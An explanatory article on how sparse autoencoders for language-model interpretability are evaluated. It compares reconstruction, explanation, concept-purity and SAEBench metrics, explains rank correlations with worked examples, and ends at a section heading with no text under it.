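# Do interpretability metrics agree? How sparse dictionaries and models are ranked by different measurements

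## What is being ranked, and how are rankings compared?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain neural networks by studying what happens inside them. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which carries the information the model has computed up to that point. People can't interpret these numbers by eye, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called a dictionary. They hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as French text or the mention of a dog.

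*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and reports that it had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The early version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) needed only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less compute than training the model, which probably helps explain why the idea spread so fast.

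Since then researchers have proposed many improved SAEs, usually with a chart on which the new design beats the old ones, but it is harder to decide what the chart should measure. A dictionary can score well because it uses few directions at a time, rebuilds the activation accurately, has directions that are easy to describe in words, or helps with a practical job like steering a model's output. These measurements often rank the same dictionaries differently, so the best dictionary can depend on which measurement is used.

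Most studies that compare metrics rank individual trained dictionaries, each with a particular SAE design and size and trained on one layer of one model. Each metric gives a dictionary a single number, usually an average over many test inputs or many directions, and the studies rank the dictionaries by that number. A few studies rank whole models instead.

### Why activations become sparse sums

Interpreting an activation one coordinate at a time, by asking what each neuron responds to, mostly fails. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that earlier research found most neurons to be polysemantic, meaning they fire in contexts that can have very little to do with one another.

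A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single number. Feature 1 adds 1 to the number and feature 2 subtracts 1, so a reading of +1 means feature 1, −1 means feature 2, and 0 means neither. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. If each appeared on half of all inputs, the same readout would recover none of it.

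The trick depends on features being rare and on a nonlinear readout, which gets feature 1 by replacing negative values of the number with zero. The best linear readout of the same number recovers only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

In the full-scale picture, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of very many feature directions, and nearly all the weights are zero on any one input. Reading the activation requires finding the directions and then the few nonzero weights. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot do this because they return at most as many directions as the activation has coordinates.

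Real models may not always fit this picture. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that language models represent days and months around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, though the interpretation is contested. One direction with one weight does not capture such a circle. An SAE will still return a reconstruction in this case, and the failure can't be detected from the reconstruction alone.

### The sparse autoencoder

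Call the activation x. The SAE's encoder turns it into a list z with one number for each latent, a latent being one unit of the dictionary:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

Each row of the matrix E works as a detector for one latent, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU is the operation from the toy example that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then turns z back into an activation:

x̂ = D·z + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and c is a constant. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore c plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by how strongly its latent is active. There are many more latents than coordinates. The dictionaries trained for *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), have about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and those in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) have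 up to 16 million, trained on activations from GPT-4.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activations, weighted by λ. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct very well by using thousands of latents on every input, with no readable structure. Training also holds the columns of D at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the activations and lengthen the columns to get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

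Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small. But a count changes in whole-number jumps, and training by gradients needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so they penalize the sum of the activations instead. Gao and colleagues point out that the sum is an imperfect substitute because it pulls every active value toward zero. A weaker activation reduces the penalty even when exactly the same latents fire.

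A lot of later work is an attempt to fix this or to control the count more directly. Seven designs come up again and again in the comparisons:

- ReLU is the original recipe, as above.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies that budget to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold does the selecting.
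- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and silences the latent below it.
- Gated SAEs separate the decision whether a latent fires from the estimate of how strongly, and penalise only the firing decision.
- P-anneal changes the penalty over the course of training, from the plain sum toward something closer to a count.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain nested sub-dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation alone.

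Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat most of these methods as different rules for allocating a limited amount of activity, and they argue that reconstruction alone cannot rank such rules. In their example, BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, which was the goal of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), but its results against JumpReLU are mixed when judged by how well the underlying model still predicts text.

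### What the metrics measure

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. If 64 of 65,000 latents fire on a typical token, L0 is 64. It is more a setting than a score, because sparsity alone doesn't make a dictionary good. L0 is informative only alongside a measure of what is lost by making the dictionary sparse.

L0 is usually reported with reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between x and x̂. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the baseline. Error falls as more latents fire and as the dictionary grows, so they consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different sizes. The standard way to present the trade-off is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, a curve showing the best reconstruction a method reaches at each L0.

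Squared error has an obvious weakness, which is that some large parts of an activation may hardly matter to the model. Loss recovered tries to deal with this by going through the model's own predictions. Researchers run the model three times: as normal, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in place of the activation. Each run gives a next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. Then

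loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. Much of that score comes from how badly a model does when a whole layer's output is set to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

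Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, which gives lower percentages. If that average produced a loss of 7.0 in the example, the same SAE would recover 96%. Scores from papers that make different choices are therefore hard to compare. The choice does not change how dictionaries rank on the same layer, model and test text, because the baseline loss and the normal loss are constant and only the loss with the reconstruction varies. It can change the ranking when a study pools several layers or models.

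Concept purity, also called monosemanticity, is the degree to which a latent responds to a single concept. For example, a latent that fires only on legal documents is purer than one that fires on both legal documents and recipes. There is no agreed formula, partly because it is unclear what counts as one concept. Legal documents could be one concept, or contracts and court rulings could be separate ones. A typical workaround starts from labelled examples. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes/no classification tasks, tried every latent as the only input to a simple classifier, and kept the best latent's score for each task. A high score means that a single latent lines up with the concept. As they acknowledge, the test depends heavily on assumptions about which concepts a model should have.

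### Scoring by explanation

The automated explanation score does not use a fixed list of concepts. Paulo and colleagues' version has three steps. First, they run the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires. They then show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which one latent fired, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a short description. In their example, the snippets include phrases about circling back and retreating, and the model describes the latent as movement or change that often indicates a return. Finally, they give a model the description and different snippets, and it predicts which ones activate the latent. If the description is accurate and the latent has a describable pattern, the predictions are correct.

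The last step can be done in several ways, which don't test quite the same thing. In simulation, the oldest method, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, the model judges only whether a whole snippet activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees a snippet with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marking is correct. Paulo and colleagues note that a description with the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

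Explanation scores also depend on how they are calculated. SAEBench uses a detection-style test with 14 snippets per latent, made up of ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most, and two sampled from its other activations. The score is the judge's share of correct answers, averaged over 1,000 latents to score a dictionary. A judge that always answered "no" would get 10 of 14 right, or 0.71, as long as none of the random snippets activated the latent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead scores detection as the area under a curve, which gives the same judge 0.5 whatever the mix of snippets. A score of 0.8 is therefore a much weaker result as a share of correct answers than as an area under a curve.

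### Why every one of these is a proxy

Researchers want to know whether a dictionary has found the features that the model itself uses. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that these features are unknown, so there is no direct way to check how well an SAE has learned them, and the field relies on proxy metrics.

The loss function is itself a proxy, and an SAE can score well on it without being interpretable. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per input. It could reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 by reserving a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

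In some special settings, researchers know the correct answer. They can build artificial activations from known directions, or train a model on chess games, where the state of the board is known. Even then, "quality" can mean more than one thing. Chanin scores SAEs on artificial data by how well their directions match the true ones and by whether their latents fire at the right times, and the two scores do not always peak at the same L0.

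For ordinary language models, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that people often conflate: that an SAE recovered the underlying structure, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that those latents reflect computations the model really performs, and that they are useful for some task. A sentiment latent, for example, may predict whether a review is positive, or let someone steer the model toward cheerful text, without playing any part when the model judges sentiment by itself. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Two metrics can therefore disagree even when both work well. They can also disagree because one is a bad proxy or both are noisy. Chanin's criteria for a good proxy include giving the same SAE the same score when only the random seed changes, and separating SAEs by clearly more than its own noise.

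### Comparing two orderings

Raw scores from different metrics are hard to compare because one metric may run from 0.95 to 0.99 and another from 0.1 to 0.4. Researchers usually compare only the rankings, after flipping metrics such as reconstruction error, where lower is better. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), with values around 0 meaning no relation.

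Kendall's tau works on pairs. For every pair of candidates, check whether both metrics prefer the same one. Tau is the number of pairs ordered alike minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. Take four dictionaries that metric 1 orders A, B, C, D and metric 2 orders B, A, D, C:

| Pair | Better under metric 1 | Better under metric 2 | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | no |
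| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | B | yes |
| B and D | B | B | yes |
| C and D | C | D | no |

Four pairs agree and two are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here each of the four dictionaries moves by one place, so S is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

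The same pair of rankings thus has a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.6, so a rho from one paper should not be compared directly with a tau from another. A change in ranking can also affect rho but not tau. If metric 2 had ordered the dictionaries B, C, A, D, two of the six pairs would again be reversed (A with B, and A with C), so tau would still be 0.33. But A would have dropped two places, and because rho squares the differences in rank, S would rise to 6 and rho would fall to 0.4.

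Tau has the more natural reading. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ordered alike is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.30 means that about 65% of pairs come out in the same order, against 50% for two unrelated metrics. This is close to a real case. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, scored 90 SAEs on explanation and on steering, which gives 4,005 pairs, and found a tau of 0.298. Ignoring ties, that is about 2,600 pairs in the same order and 1,400 reversed. Someone who used one score to choose between two of these SAEs at random would pick the better one on the other score roughly two times in three. (Wang and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which corrects for ties.)

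A pooled figure like this can be misleading when a third factor affects both metrics. If sparser dictionaries tend to score better on both, the overall tau will be positive even if the metrics don't agree at all among equally sparse dictionaries. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute tau within groups that share an architecture, a sparsity level or an underlying model.

The number of candidates matters at least as much. Four dictionaries with no ties can be ranked in only 24 orders, and rho can change only in steps of 0.2. If two metrics were unrelated, rho would be 0.6 or more in 5 of those 24 orders and tau would be 0.33 or more in 9. They would agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. The worked example is therefore no evidence that the two metrics are related.

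Chanin compares metrics on panels of only four SAEs. The agreement for one panel is a rho of 0.44, which no single pair of untied four-item rankings can produce, so it must be an average over many pairs of metrics. The average is steadier than the rho for any one pair, but every pair ranks the same four SAEs, so using more metrics does not increase the number of dictionaries compared.

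## Does a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier mean a more useful dictionary?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers usually promoted new SAE designs with charts of reconstruction against L0. Karvonen and colleagues note that the work on TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal mostly aimed at better reconstruction. Some researchers also reported explanation scores or other tests, but the results were often inconclusive, so reconstruction at a given L0 became the default way to decide whether a design was an improvement.

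There is a decent argument that a better frontier means a more useful dictionary, although an SAE can also reconstruct activations well for reasons other than having found the right directions. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, a dictionary that contains those directions can reconstruct activations with very few latents, while one with the wrong directions will need more latents or leave more error. Better reconstruction at the same L0 would then suggest that the SAE had found the right directions.

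### Perfect reconstruction without an explanation

The extreme case is the infinitely wide dictionary mentioned earlier, which has a separate latent for every activation. No real dictionary can beat its score, but each of its latents would mean only something like "the ninth token of this particular sentence". *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how real dictionaries could approach the same limit. As dictionaries grow, they tend to split one concept into several narrower ones, and if the splitting never stopped, every data point would end up with its own latent.

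Perfect reconstruction is just as easy at the other end of the chart. Principal component analysis on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gives 2,304 directions, one for each coordinate of the activation, and rebuilds every activation exactly when nearly all of them are active. Karvonen and colleagues plot it as a baseline.

Nobody trains dictionaries at either extreme, and researchers normally compare designs at the same width and a similar L0, where neither trick is available. So the frontier might still be a decent guide to the dictionaries people train, even though the thought experiment shows that it can't be the definition of a good one.

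Milder versions of the problem turn up at ordinary sizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found one on artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*. They tested the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. This more thorough search improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between the true directions, without learning the directions themselves.

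A test on real language models points the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay near their random starting values while the other parts trained normally. According to Shi and colleagues, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so at least 64% of its squared length still came from the random starting direction. When these SAEs' reconstructions replaced the original activations, the models predicted text about as well as with fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. ReLU SAEs are the weakest of the common designs on this measure, so matching them is a fairly low standard, but a dictionary can do it with directions that stayed near their random starting values.

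### What SAEBench measured

The main large test of the frontier is SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs, covering all seven designs described earlier, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640, but designs with a sparsity penalty can't hit a target exactly, and the actual values range from 20 to 1,000. The activations came from the middle layers of two models, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which removes one common reason that results from separate papers differ.

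They then scored the SAEs on eight metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | A simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from one to five latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | The latent for a general concept still fires on its special cases |
| Interpretability | Automated explanation | A language model can predict from a description where a latent fires |
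| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves its other facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other subjects |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier |
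| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

Sparse probing uses 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets. For each task, it selects the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and the main reported result uses a single latent. RAVEL's standard example is to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about the language spoken there remains French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other facts stay unchanged.

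SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The training data might contain biographies of professors who are all men and nurses who are all women, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. The researchers then set to zero the latents most closely tied to gender (20 of them in the main results) and test the classifier on a balanced set:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − biased accuracy)

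If the biased classifier gets 60% right, deletion raises this to 74%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 95%, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.4. A dictionary scores well if it confines gender information to a few latents that encode little else.

### How the rankings compare

The clearest comparison is among the 65,000-latent dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B. The frontier here uses loss recovered, and its order applies at L0 below 100.

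| Design | Place on the frontier | Results on other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | Often hard to tell from TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal |
| TopK | 2 | Often hard to tell from BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal |
| JumpReLU | 3 | Often hard to tell from BatchTopK, TopK, Gated and P-anneal |
| Gated | 4 | Behind P-anneal on absorption |
| Matryoshka | 5 | Best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing, at L0 of 40 to 200 |
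| P-anneal | 6 | Ahead of Gated on absorption |
| ReLU | 7 | Worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but best on one-latent probing at L0 above 200 |

Matryoshka ranks behind four other designs on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, yet Karvonen and colleagues count it as the winner on 5 of the 8 metrics. Its reconstruction is slightly worse, but it leads by about 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR, probably because its nested sub-dictionaries protect general concepts. In a toy experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE's latent for a general concept did not activate when a more specific concept was present, and the nested version avoided this.

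A rank correlation could easily hide this result. If some metric moved Matryoshka from fifth place to first and left the other six designs in their frontier order, only 4 of the 21 pairs would be reversed. Kendall's tau would be 0.62, and 81% of pairs would agree. The frontier would look like a good guide overall, even though its top design was not the best on that metric.

Matryoshka's five wins are weaker evidence than they seem. The sparse probing result is close to a tie, and Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka "near best" on it in one account and best in another. SCR and TPP are similar metrics that both delete latents and check classifiers on the same two datasets. Chanin recommends against using either, partly because the scores can fall as an SAE trains. Without those two, Matryoshka still leads on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and on RAVEL, whose combined score held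 up reasonably well in his tests. The case for Matryoshka still holds, but it rests on two or three measurements.

P-anneal and Gated SAEs show a smaller conflict of the same kind, with some outside support from earlier work by Karvonen and others, described by Shi and colleagues, on models trained to play chess and Othello. Gated SAEs again did better on loss recovered, while P-anneal SAEs matched or beat them at representing the board. In the same experiments, dictionaries with 8,192 latents represented the board better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes could not be told apart by their reconstruction and sparsity scores.

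ReLU's lead on one-latent probing deserves less weight because it appears only at L0 above 200, where few people use SAEs. Probing scores also fall in a narrow range for every design, so small differences can determine the ranking.

Changing the training recipe can also change a ranking. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues presented as a drawback of the field's focus on the frontier. After they improved the ReLU training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The researchers now think the earlier ReLU SAEs looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning that they never fired. The later Matryoshka result is therefore better evidence that the frontier can be misleading than this original example, which was mostly a training problem.

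Researchers built the remaining five designs in the table mainly for reconstruction. At low L0, these designs differ clearly on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, but the other metrics often can't distinguish them. Perhaps the gains in reconstruction didn't make the dictionaries more useful, or perhaps usefulness improved a little and the other metrics are too noisy to detect it. The SAEBench results alone can't settle which is true, and the answer matters a lot for judging whether two years of work on the frontier were worthwhile.

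### The ranking moves with L0, width and model

L0 affects most of the scores in different directions. Lower L0 often makes latents easier to explain, while higher L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP, and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR tend to do best at intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. But RAVEL and TPP scores are highest at L0 above 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 where earlier researchers had found the most interpretable latents.

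A comparison between a dictionary with an L0 of 40 and one with an L0 of 160 may mostly reflect the difference in L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training every design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves.

The order of the designs changes with L0 as well. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most have about the same loss recovered, and only P-anneal and ReLU score lower. Above 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead on the other metrics. So the designs are clearly ordered on the frontier only in the lower half of the recommended range, where Matryoshka ranks fifth.

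As dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and explanation scores generally rise for every design. But absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also gets worse for most designs, while Matryoshka generally improves. Karvonen and colleagues found similar trends in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of JumpReLU SAEs, at widths up to a million latents and on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

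Deleting 20 latents removes a much smaller share of a large dictionary than of a small one, which could by itself make SCR fall with width. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by varying the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, and most designs without nested sub-dictionaries still did worse at the larger size. The wider dictionaries also used more training compute, since every SAE trained on the same number of tokens.

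Explanation scores therefore agree with reconstruction when width changes and disagree with it when L0 changes. Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether these metrics conflict if one varied dictionary width and the other varied L0.

The results also depend on the underlying model. Reconstruction trends in Pythia-160M were similar to those in Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which probably represents concepts such as professions and demographics less well, leaving less for any dictionary to separate. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their main ranking comes from one layer of one model, so Matryoshka's advantage could instead be specific to that layer.

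### Rebuilding the activation or preserving the behaviour

A sparsity–reconstruction frontier can use either squared error on the activation or damage to the model's predictions as its measure of reconstruction. Braun and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two can give very different results.

They worked with GPT-2 small and dictionaries that started with 46,080 latents. Their standard SAEs used the usual loss. For their end-to-end SAEs, they stopped rewarding accurate activations altogether. They put the SAE's output back into the model, ran the remaining layers without changing them, and trained the SAE on this loss:

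loss = KL(predictions with the SAE, original predictions) + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

KL divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. An end-to-end SAE can ignore any part of the activation that doesn't affect the model's output.

At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the standard ones did. The researchers also picked three SAEs from layer 6 that did roughly equal damage to the model (its normal loss is 3.139):

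| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ranking reverses on squared error, where the end-to-end SAEs do much worse than the standard SAE. In layer 10, their reconstructions had only about 15% of the original activation's length, compared with 91% for the standard SAE. Some of this error is harmless because GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, but the directions of the reconstructions were also less accurate.

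Braun and colleagues argue that the frontier based on the effect on predictions matters more, because an explanation of a network should account for what the network does. They also raise the main objection, that a model can reach the same predictions through different computations. They found signs of this in the end-to-end SAEs, where activations in later layers drifted far from their normal values and two training runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. They therefore made the version in the last row, which also penalises squared error at every later layer. It kept most of the efficiency, stayed much closer to the model's usual computation, and learned similar latents across seeds.

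Squared error can reward a standard SAE for tracking a direction that the model barely uses, as happened at layer 10. The direction along which activations vary most there comes almost entirely from unusual activations at the first token of each text. In a map of the learned latents, one region held 593 standard latents that pointed partly away from this direction, against 2 from the version that also used later layers. When Braun and colleagues swapped in values from other texts along this direction, at every position except the first, the model's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions of greatest variance.

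These gains did not lower explanation scores. On samples of about 200 latents per dictionary, the version with later layers scored the same as standard SAEs at equal L0. At equal damage to the model, it scored 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10.

Shi and colleagues (2026) use the 593 latents as evidence that researchers need to measure variance and behavioural effect separately. They also cite a newer experiment in which Gurnee and others split a concept's direction in a language model into a small part tied to the words the model is disposed to produce and a large remainder. The small part held 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's small part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues know of no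 replication, but the gap is very large.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, which probably limited its use. To reduce compute, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes training on squared error first and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens.

Switching to the behavioural frontier doesn't remove the conflict in SAEBench, because Karvonen and colleagues already rank designs by loss recovered and Matryoshka still comes fifth.

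### The case for keeping the frontier

Reconstruction error separates dictionaries more precisely than other metrics do. Chanin tracked four deliberately different SAEs through training and found that none of SAEBench's other metrics separated them as clearly or as consistently. Reconstruction may be the only score that shows the small improvements a researcher needs to see when tuning a design. It also needs no labels and covers everything the dictionary does, while the supervised tests cover only a few dozen concepts and therefore a small fraction of the latents.

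The frontier also correctly shows the biggest difference between designs. ReLU comes last on the frontier and on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Switching from ReLU to any of the newer designs because of the frontier would have been a good choice on most measures.

There is also some support from outside language models. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a model of chest X-rays and measured how specific each latent was to a single medical finding. SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction generally had more specific latents, except at very low L0, where latents became less specific again. All the SAEs shared one design, so even if the frontier is useful for tuning that design, it may not be useful for choosing between designs.

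Precision also doesn't help if a metric measures the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues point out that reconstruction metrics, the most discriminating in Chanin's audit, measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, not whether it has found the model's features.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the frontier as "necessary but not sufficient". Even "necessary" seems a little strong, since Matryoshka gives up some reconstruction but does better on other measures, and the end-to-end SAEs reconstruct activations poorly while preserving the model's behaviour with fewer latents. The frontier works better as a minimum standard. A design that falls as far behind as ReLU is probably worse for most purposes, but the small gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is a poor reason to choose BatchTopK.

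## Why can better reconstruction mean less pure concepts?

Matryoshka SAEs may trail on the frontier partly because latents that blend several concepts can reconstruct better than pure ones, so blending can contribute to a good reconstruction score. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea, work out when blending helps reconstruction, and use the theorem to judge the metrics in SAEBench. The theorem and the account of blending hold up well, but their use of the theorem to judge the metrics does not.

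### Impurity as a third axis

Rate and distortion are terms from information theory. Rate is the number of bits used to send a message, and distortion is the error in the message received. For an SAE, rate is L0 and distortion is the reconstruction error. Neither measures whether a latent represents one concept or several.

Mencattini and colleagues add polysemanticity as a third axis. Impurity is a simpler name for it, since it is the opposite of concept purity. They compare each latent's direction with every true concept direction, keep the closest match, and measure how far the latent is from that match:

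P = average over latents of (1 − cos² of the angle to the closest concept)

A latent that points exactly at one concept contributes 0. One that points halfway between two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so it contributes 0.5, and an even blend of three contributes 0.67. The formula measures only blending, so ten latents that all point at the same concept would score a perfect 0, as would a dictionary of pure latents that leaves out most concepts.

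The theorem is about the best SAE in some class, such as all TopK SAEs of a given width. Let R*(D₀, P₀) be the lowest L0 that any SAE in the class can reach while keeping its error at or below D₀ and its impurity at or below P₀. Requiring purer latents, which means lowering P₀, can only raise R* or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the lowest error at a given L0.

The proof is short and needs no assumptions about concepts or data. A stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't be better than the best of a larger set that contains it. The same is true of any extra requirement, just as the fastest red car is never faster than the fastest car of any colour. The theorem therefore shows that a stricter limit can't improve the best result, but not that it makes the best result worse.

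### When a blended latent wins

To find out when purity makes reconstruction worse, the researchers use a much simpler setting. The true concepts are orthogonal, and each is either present at strength 1 or absent. The SAE has no constant terms, and each latent's direction is the sum of some of the concepts' directions. The reconstruction then either contains a concept or doesn't, so the squared error is the number of concepts it misses plus the number it wrongly adds.

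Pure dictionaries obey a neat rule in this world:

expected error + L0 = expected number of active concepts

Suppose that each latent in a pure dictionary fires only when its concept is present, and that no two latents cover the same concept. Each time a latent fires, it adds 1 to L0 and removes exactly 1 from the error, so the dictionary can reduce the error only by raising L0 by the same amount. A latent that covers two concepts can remove 2 from the error while adding only 1 to L0.

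Suppose there are three concepts, i, j and k, but the dictionary has only two latents, which can both fire on the same input. Concepts i and j often appear together, as "ship" and "sea" might. The table gives the error of three possible dictionaries on each kind of input.

| Concepts present | Probability | Pure latents for j and k | Pure latents for i and j | Joint i+j latent and pure k latent |
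|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| j | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| i and j | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i and k | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and k | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| none | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| **L0** | | **0.65** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

The joint latent fires only when i and j are both present. The dictionary that contains it has a reconstruction loss of 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the pure dictionary for j and k, and it also has a lower L0. Replacing the j latent with the joint one reduces the loss by 1 whenever i and j are both present (probability 0.25) and increases it by 1 whenever j appears without i (probability 0.15). In this setting, the replacement lowers the average loss exactly when i is present more than half of the time that j is.

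A pure dictionary with latents for i and j has a lower error than the one for j and k. Its error is 0.25, the same as the blended dictionary's, but its L0 is 0.75 and the blended dictionary's is 0.50. The rule predicts this, since the average input has 1.00 active concepts, and error and L0 add up to 1.00 for both pure dictionaries but only 0.75 for the blended one. If k appears alone on 25% of inputs instead of 10%, the blended dictionary also has the lowest error, at 0.25 against at least 0.35 for every pure pair.

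Blending concepts improves reconstruction here because the dictionary has fewer latents than concepts. With a third latent, it could represent all three concepts with no error and no impurity, at an L0 of 1.00.

### Blending outside the toy model

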